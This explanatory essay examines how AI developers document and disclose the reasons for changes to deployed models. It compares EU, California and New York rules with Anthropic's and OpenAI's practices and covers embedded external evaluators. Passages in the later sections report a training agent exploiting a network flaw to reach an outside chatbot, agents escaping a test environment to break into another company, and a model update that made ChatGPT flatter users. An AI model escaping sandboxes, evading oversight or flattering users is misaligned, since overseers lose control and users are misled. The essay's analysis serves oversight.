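The March reduction in effort resembles the GPT-4o decision in that Anthropic knew about the drawback but gave it too little weight. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, the company explained its reason inside the product when it made the change. Users could see the reason but still disagreed with it, and they persuaded Anthropic after about five weeks. The second change was a reasonable decision, but its code had a bug. Anthropic had evidence for the word limits, but its tests were too narrow to detect the harm.

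The diagnosis was slow because each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the overall effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not easily distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce, and confirming its cause took more than a week. Such an investigation could well start from one dated list of every change and the users it reached. Anthropic may well have had one, since it dates the changes so precisely.

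Better review would probably have done more than better notes to prevent the bug itself. The purpose of the change was clear enough, but several human and automated reviewers still missed the bug. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Fifty days passed between the first change and the full explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and users had complained that the company "gaslit" them by acting as though nothing was wrong. Anthropic's account is nonetheless more useful than most of the earlier ones because it gives the date, purpose and test evidence for each change, though it does not name who approved them.

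Anthropic addressed the narrow tests by promising to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to introduce changes gradually if they might make the model less intelligent, and built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It addressed the late explanation by opening an account on X to explain product decisions.

OpenAI had made its own promises after the GPT-4o episode, including to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* suggest that it has kept them in part. In June 2025, for example, it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week and explained that automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Entries usually give a purpose but list known limitations less often, and none of the five entries on updates to its Instant models between January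 and May 2026 lists any.

The notes can also be late. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking at two settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally shortened the thinking time at the Extended setting, which is for people who would rather wait for a more careful answer. The notes have no January entry about this. OpenAI disclosed the mistake 25 days later, on 4 February, when it restored the setting.

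## What do laws and official codes require developers to write down?

Probably no AI law then in force required OpenAI to disclose its mistake with GPT-5.2's thinking time. The main laws on advanced AI deal with catastrophic harm or with sensitive uses such as hiring and lending, so they mostly don't cover a chatbot giving hastier answers. Within those areas, though, several of them require developers to write down their reasons.

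This section compares whether laws and codes require a developer that makes a change after release to record the purpose of the change, why it judged the change acceptable and which risks it knew about. It also compares who may read the record. No law or code discussed here requires all of this for every change. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, but it is voluntary, covers only changes that bear on very serious risks, and most of what developers write under it goes to a regulator.

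The table compares the Code's safety and security chapter with two annexes of the EU's AI Act and with two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

| Text | Purpose of a later change | Why it was acceptable | Known risks | Who may read the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | If the change is a key design choice | If the change is a key design choice | Yes, for the system as a whole | National authorities |
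| AI Act, Annex XI | If the change is a key design choice | If the change is a key design choice | Test results, for the most capable models | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Code of Practice | Not expressly | Yes, if the change undermines the earlier safety justification | Yes, on the same condition | AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | Summary of catastrophic risks, if the model is "substantially modified" | The public, with redactions |

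### Design choices and later changes in the AI Act

*Annex IV*, as published by the European Commission, lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system must contain. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement, or because it is part of a product that already has to meet EU safety rules, such as a medical device.

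The company that provides such a system must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". It must also describe any trade-offs it made to comply with the Act, the unintended outcomes it can foresee, and the sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people responsible for its test reports must sign and date them. The file also includes the company's formal declaration that the system complies with the law, so a regulator could compare the dates to see whether the tests came before the declaration. Azarang found that release software lacked this check.

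A separate item in Annex IV requires a description of "relevant changes made by the provider to the system through its ..." but does not mention the reasons for them.

If BankGPT's bank were in the EU, for example, the assistant would probably become high-risk once it issued conditional mortgage approvals, because it would then be assessing people's credit. The bank's file might explain why the assistant originally had to refer customers to staff, but record only that a later version is allowed to name a product. A regulator would then know why the bank set the old rule but not why it changed it.

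The regulator could reply that letting the assistant recommend products is itself a key design choice, so the file needs a new rationale. This seems the better reading, because Article 11 of the Act requires providers to keep the documentation up to date, and a file that justifies a rule the system no longer follows is out of date. But Annex IV doesn't define "key" or "relevant". The bank could also update its file by overwriting the old rationale, and a later evaluator then couldn't see that the bank had once relied on a loan officer's check. The bank must state in the file how the current version relates to previous ones, which would show that something had changed but not necessarily why.

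Annex IV requires more detail about changes that the provider plans in advance. If the bank intended from the start to retrain the assistant every quarter on new transcripts, it would have to describe those changes in detail beforehand and explain how the retrained system would continue to comply. It would also need signed test reports for the changes. The bank could not have documented the edited sentence this way, because nobody had planned the edit when the assistant was launched.

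*Annex XI*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies to general-purpose models such as GPT-5, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. It repeats the phrase about key design choices, rationale and assumptions, but requires this information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Developers must also describe where their training data came from and how they filtered it. If a model poses systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market, the developer must also provide its evaluation results and describe its adversarial testing and fine-tuning. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations.

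Annex XI has no item for later changes, although developers must keep this documentation current too. It also splits the record of a single product between two companies. BankGPT's supplier would explain its design choices in the Annex XI file for the AI Office and national authorities, while the bank would explain its own in the Annex IV file. The supplier must give the bank some technical information, but not the whole Annex XI file. If the supplier retrained the model in a way that changed BankGPT's advice, the bank might have to justify its system without knowing why the model had changed.

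Article 18 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their documentation available to national authorities for ten years after a system goes on the market or into use. Annex XI itself does not set a retention period.

These duties start at different times because the EU amended the Act in 2026. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. For uses such as credit assessment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For high-risk systems in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The Act therefore does not yet require any bank to keep an Annex IV file. The duties for general-purpose models,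 including Annex XI, have applied since August 2025, and the amendment left them in place.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, covers only models with systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They describe the Code as voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office that its alternative way of complying is adequate.

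The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so any enforcement record covers only four months.

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 of the Code lists the reasons the report must give, starting with a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The justification must include the safety margin, which allows for things the developer may have got wrong, such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do or safeguards that users learn to get around.

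The developer must then state the conditions it can reasonably foresee under which this justification would no longer hold. Suppose it considers a model's hacking skills acceptable partly because the model can't run code by itself. The report should state that giving the model a tool for running code would undermine that judgement. A product team that wants to add such a tool a year later can then see that the approval depended on the model not having one. BankGPT's file needed the same kind of entry about the loan officer's check. Annex IV's "assumptions" could cover some of this, but only the Code expressly requires developers to write down what would invalidate their justification.

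Measure 7.2 requires developers to describe how they decided to proceed, including whether and how independent evaluators influenced the decision. Anthropic chose to discuss Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, but a signatory in that position today would have to explain to the AI Office whether and how the warning influenced its decision.

Measure 7.6 governs what happens after release. A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five kinds of example:

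- One of the conditions that the developer listed has come about.
- The model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
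- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

If the developer causes the problem by deliberately changing a model and offering the changed version on the market, it must reassess the risks and finish the update before the change goes live. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. The first rule is particularly useful for finding out the real reasons for a decision, because the developer has to commit to a justification before it knows how the change will turn out.

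At least every six months, a signatory also sends the AI Office an updated report on any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

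Each updated report includes a changelog, with a version number and a date, that describes "how and why the Model Report has been updated". The changelog gives reasons for revising the report, not for changing the model. In the hacking example, an adequate entry might state that the developer revised the risk estimates because the model could now run code, without explaining why the developer wanted it to run code.

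The rest of the updated report fills part of this gap, since it must contain a new justification under Measure 7.2 and a new account of the decision to proceed. The AI Office would learn which risks the developer had identified and why it considered the model safe enough with the new tool, but might still not learn the tool's purpose. An official who only has to decide whether the risk is acceptable may not need to know the purpose. It matters to anyone asking whether a less dangerous change would have achieved the same purpose, or whether the developer could now remove the tool without losing anything it cares about.

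A larger limitation is that many consequential changes would never trigger an update. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code mentions public mental health as one area to consider. If a signatory today repeated the GPT-4o change that made ChatGPT flatter its users, it could plausibly conclude that its justification still held, although a signatory that had taken mental health seriously might conclude the opposite.

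A Model Report must include the system prompt, so the AI Office would eventually see Grok's instructions. But a developer must update the report immediately after an edit only if the edit materially undermines the safety justification. When Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort, it made the tool less capable, which would hardly make a catastrophe more likely. A change like that might appear in the next six-monthly report, long after users had complained and Anthropic had reversed it.

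### Who can read the reports, and for how long

The AI Office receives far more than the public does. Under Measure 7.7, it gets the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and each update within five business days of the developer's final approval. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the reasons for proceeding that Measure 7.2 requires, but the descriptions of architecture and testing can come later.

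The developer has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The developer can leave out its reasons for accepting the risk and remove anything commercially sensitive. An outside researcher, or a bank that has built its product on the model, would usually have to rely on this summary.

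Measure 10.1 of the Code also requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, and their justifications for choosing certain methods, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they followed the Code. These records could include decisions that never led to a new Model Report, such as a decision that a change was too small to need one, but the AI Office would have to know enough to ask for them.

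Signatories need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office requests it. This spares them some paperwork but is hard to reconcile with the Code's argument about serious incidents. The Code warns that relevant information is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident, and concludes that developers should document it beforehand. The same reasoning applies to decisions. If the reasons for a change are spread across chat messages and test reports, staff who compile them two years later will have to decide which ones mattered.

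The retention periods have a similar weakness. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. The ten-year rule appears before the paragraph on key decisions, and the Code does not make clear whether the rule covers records of those decisions.

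### California and New York: reasons for a new policy, not a new model

The American state laws cover a narrower set of dangers. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The act imposes the heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California uses the same thresholds.

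California's law has applied since January 2026. Its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When the developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must also publish a transparency report, which can take the form of a system card. The report lists basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

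The developer therefore has to disclose something about a modified model's known risks, but not why it modified the model or why it found the results acceptable. "Intended uses" describes what the model is for, which the modification may not change.

Both states require a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that relaxed its written rule on when a model needs stronger safeguards would therefore have to explain why publicly. But if it weakened the safeguards on a particular model without changing its written rules, it would have to publish at most a new summary of the risks. The 30-day window also means the company can write the justification after it has changed the policy and heard the criticism. The Code, by contrast, requires the justification for a deliberate change to a model before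 the change reaches customers.

Companies have a lot of freedom to decide when these duties apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that California doesn't define "material modification". The framework must describe how the developer determines that a model is "substantially modified", so the developer both writes the test and applies it. But the test is public, so critics can compare it with what the company does.

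California also lets a developer redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves any reasons the developer redacted from a published document. Neither this section nor New York's equivalent provision contains a general duty to keep the internal discussions behind the document.

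The requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks could make these laws much stronger. In New York, failing to comply can cost a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. If a company promised in its framework to record the reasons for every change to a released model, that promise would become a legal duty. However, the requirement also gives cautious lawyers an incentive to keep promises vague, and a company that regretted its promise could withdraw it by publishing a new framework with a justification.

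New York could also add requirements. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to explain substantial modifications would seem to qualify, though developers might challenge it as going beyond what the legislature intended.

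Illinois followed the other two states in July 2026 with a law that goes further on access. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. An auditor could therefore read internal records of a decision to modify a model. But the audit assesses compliance, so a company with a modest framework could pass even if it recorded few reasons for its decisions.

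The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists only these three states as having enacted such laws, which Congress could still override. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would displace state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care might encourage better records, since a company accused of carelessness would want to show what it knew and why it went ahead, but it might equally encourage lawyers to keep damaging doubts out of writing. If the federal law replaced the state ones without a similar rule, the public would lose its right to a justification for changed frameworks. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the House's own bill, H.R. 9925, as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework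 for overseeing frontier AI.

### Decisions that stay inside the company

Most of these duties begin when a model reaches customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a 2025 federal bill require when a company uses a model only internally. Such models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's code and computers. Some are "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request.

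A company might let its researchers use an unreleased model to write code and launch experiments. Under California and New York law, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so this internal use doesn't require a transparency report. The company's framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither state defines that word, so the company could treat its first month of use as a trial rather than extensive use.

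The EU rules are less settled. The Code requires a Model Report when a model goes on the market, and this one hasn't. But a recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law) treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system that is in service, and under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models in real operational use. But they also expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general framework for purely internal systems, because the detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market. These two views are hard to reconcile, and the question will stay open until the AI Office or a court decides it. The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, though using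 a model to speed up commercial development probably doesn't qualify.

In February, the company trains its model daily on internal data, connects it to new tools and lets it direct other AI systems. Each step looks minor. Under the Code, the company judges whether its safety justification has been materially undermined, and under the state laws it applies its own criteria for a substantial modification. It could honestly decide that no single change meets either test, even though the model at the end of the month can do far more than the one it assessed in January. Kwon and Casper use a similar example to argue that companies can miss or avoid a reassessment by looking at each change in isolation. A record linking every change to the January assessment would make the combined effect easier to see, but none of these laws clearly requires one.

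Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. From January 2027, they must also send these summaries to a new office in New York. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, which in New York needs the office's agreement. New York limits access to authorised staff and exempts the summaries from public records requests, but the office may share them with other government bodies.

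The summaries could alert officials to a danger that no outsider would otherwise know about. But they don't have to include the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for verifying them independently. The summaries cover the company's assessment of the risk, not its reasons for each change in February. An official who read that the risk remained low would have trouble finding out whether the company had considered the new tools together or only one at a time.

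Other provisions may reveal a problem later. California protects certain employees who report dangers. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York requires them to do so within 72 hours. New York also requires large developers to register, but the register lists companies, not the models they use internally. The 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have let the Department of Energy request a company's code, training data and model weights. Those materials could help experts reconstruct what the company built, but they would contain few of the reasons for its decisions.

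Kwon and Casper's paper analyzes legal texts, so it shows what companies could leave unrecorded, not what they actually omit. Some companies already tell outside evaluators more than these laws require. For example, METR has had access to internal models. Kwon and Casper accept that a stricter boundary between research and deployment could burden legitimate research, a concern that companies share.

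If the company has signed the Code and releases the model in the autumn, it will have to send the AI Office a report that justifies the finished version and describes how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. By then the staff who approved the February changes may have moved to other projects, and the Code does not clearly require the report to explain why they gave the model each tool.

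## What do AI companies disclose about their own reasons?

Some AI companies publish more about their decisions than the law requires. Their explanations are longest when they release a major model or rewrite their safety rules, and much shorter when they change a model that people already use. Evaluators with inside access to Anthropic and OpenAI can also ask about reasons that neither company has published.

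### Releasing a model and changing it later

Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, its staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has reached a level that poses severe risks, and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews both before making its recommendation. OpenAI publishes redacted summaries of the tests and of the reasoning behind the decision.

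OpenAI published its assessments of the Astra model's cyber risk as it made them, so readers can follow how the estimate changed and how the company responded. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the unfinished model might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating after more tests. OpenAI now believed that Astra, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The post also described the stronger safeguards the rating required.

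OpenAI has published less about decisions it takes before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The most detailed news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains why the step from research to staff use matters. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before giving the model this access, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it would behave.

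That is a clear justification for having the review, but an outsider can't learn from it why a particular model passed. The system card might explain that, but it appears only at public release.

OpenAI does disclose some failures during development. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

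OpenAI's safety cases should eventually fill part of the gap before release. Its September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misbehaviour during training, and the company is working on a framework to make them standard. The guidelines are public, but an outside evaluator has had to negotiate access to safety case documentation.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model and, since February 2026, a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports also cover some models that only its staff use, and they explain why the company decided to proceed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the known faults in their behaviour are unlikely to do much harm. A researcher who finds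 evidence of hidden capabilities can therefore see which part of the argument it weakens.

Neither company gives nearly this much detail when it changes a deployed model. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, a typical notice, announces wider restrictions and gives their purpose, which is to prevent new ways of breaking widely used encryption. When OpenAI updates a model, it may run what it calls lighter-touch evaluations to decide whether the change calls for new safeguards or a revised report to the EU, but it doesn't commit to publishing the results. If staff conclude that an update is too small to matter, outsiders may never learn that they considered the question.

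Other developers disclose less about who decides and why. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' published policies in late 2025. Google DeepMind named several councils that might approve its response to a model with a dangerous capability, but did not specify which would do so in a given case. It promised to share information about such a model with governments in confidence. xAI did not define how it decides whether to deploy a model. It argued that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, which is reasonable in principle but does not let readers predict what would stop a release. The institute found no published safety framework for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

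### How Anthropic rewrote its safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Early versions consisted mainly of conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If it couldn't get them ready in time, it would pause development and deployment.

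Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new texts in detail.

| Earlier policy | Version 3.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | No such commitment | A company that pauses alone lets less careful developers set the pace |
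| Future models need protection against theft by foreign states | A recommendation for the whole industry | One company can't achieve the highest levels of protection alone |
| A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | No such commitment; the remaining threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress | Thresholds in general proved ambiguous |
| Radiological and nuclear risks covered, cyber operations under assessment | Both removed | None given in the policy |

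Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also added the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding.

Anthropic (2026) admitted in its announcement that some of its original expectations had been wrong. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but nobody could tell for certain when a model had crossed one. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Meanwhile, the US government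 had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a bad incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

These reasons are specific enough to argue with. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. If the underlying problem is that no company can realistically slow down alone, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism with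 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation.

Anthropic's silence about why it dropped cyber operations looks more important now than it did in February. Williams and Freund guessed that the company might consider the dropped risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but within seven months OpenAI had rated Astra Critical on cyber risk. Anthropic still manages the risk through other policies that restrict cyber misuse, as the encryption notice shows. But a later employee who wanted to check whether the original reason for the removal still held would not find one stated.

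On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing a junior researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. Its announcement discussed ambiguous thresholds using biology as the example and didn't mention this one. A suspicious reader could conclude that the company removed the rule just before it would have applied. A more generous reader could point out that Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and that the August Risk Report makes much the same kind of argument as the old rule required. Both readings fit the public record, and under either one Anthropic is no longer required to make that argument.

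### Following the argument between versions

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page with every version of the RSP and a summary of most changes. As of May 2026, the page also had redlines marking each altered passage for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest rewrites. Without a redline, readers have to notice for themselves what was removed, though a redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable.

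Anthropic's promise to pause weakened over time. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version broadened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. The change in February was therefore less abrupt than it seemed to people who had thought the pause was unconditional.

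The page explains smaller changes better. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed testing produced worse results. Readers can see the missed deadline next to the new rule and decide whether the explanation is convincing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or significantly changed, which makes it harder for the company to lower a target unnoticed.

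*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer promised such a pause, although version 3.1 had clarified that the company remained free to pause. On 2 December, the version in force was still *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, which warns that a developer that pauses development alone could make the world less safe. The pause may be compatible with that warning, since it covers release and not development. Circumstances had also changed, because OpenAI had halted some of its own training in August. But Anthropic had not yet revised the policy's argument, so readers had to use Amodei's essay and the news to work out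 how the pause fit the policy.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also revising its rules, the Preparedness Framework. One reason was the breach, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Another was that Astra was approaching the Critical threshold. Like Anthropic, OpenAI reopened its rules when a model was about to test them. Such a revision can be a sensible response to new evidence or a convenient one, and outsiders need the old text, the new text and the dates to judge which.

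A change to OpenAI's Model Spec can affect how every later model behaves. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI explained that more capable models will meet situations the instructions don't cover and will need to use judgement there. This explains the overall approach, but it is less help in working out whether OpenAI retired a particular instruction because it thought models no longer needed it or because it had decided the instruction was wrong.

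### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside an AI company can read internal files and talk to the people who made a decision. METR's team at Anthropic, announced in October 2026, has six members. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research that month showed that even limited redactions can matter a lot.

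On 12 September, Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

| Evaluator | Scope | Publication | Possible evidence of past reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Own reports, with narrow redactions | Internal files and conversations with staff |
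| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight; six people for four months | Two reports | Records of changes to training; researchers who can give context |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Own findings | Monitoring records from the run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of internal alignment tests; six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only | Safety case documentation |
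| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons as the work progresses | Little, since its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agrees, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. The public report can't include results on models that only OpenAI's staff use, but the complete findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to act on them.

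Of the four at OpenAI, Apollo has the best chance of reconstructing why the company did something. Two of the claims it will test are that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, and that models have not attempted this during internal use. To check them, its staff will look at records of how OpenAI intervened in training as well as how the finished model behaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. But Apollo is checking whether OpenAI's claims are true, and it could confirm one without finding out whether anybody relied on it when approving the model.

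A rule about what employees tell Apollo could also keep reasons out of its reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Independent evidence is often available for a technical fact, such as which data the company used, but is much harder to find for a reason that people only discussed aloud. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that the team had doubts about a training method but went ahead to meet a deadline. If nobody wrote this down, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a useful protection, but readers still wouldn't learn about the deadline.

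Anthropic's RSP provides for another kind of outside check, in which expert reviewers read a Risk Report with few or no redactions and publicly assess the company's reasoning and decisions. This comes closer to examining reasons than most of the work at OpenAI does. But in February, Anthropic required such a review only for models far more capable than its current ones, and only if the public version of the report was heavily redacted. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers.

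### Internal audit

A company could also examine its own past decisions systematically, as banks and listed companies do. Internal auditors check whether an organisation's controls work and report directly to its board, so that the managers they examine can't suppress the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outside checks of AI companies covered governance, as opposed to models and security. The EU's Code of Practice now expects signatories to assign someone to assure the board that their risk management is adequate, but lets them decide how.

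Gomez and colleagues propose auditing models, the systems around them, and governance, which includes who can approve a release and who can override a safeguard. They judge governance audits to be the cheapest, the least disruptive to a launch and the longest valid, because a company's lines of authority change more slowly than its models. These audits are also the most relevant to tracing reasons. An auditor could take one release, read the internal reports, interview the staff involved and find out whether a known objection reached the person who approved the release. For GPT-4o, an auditor would have had to find out what happened to the testers' concerns.

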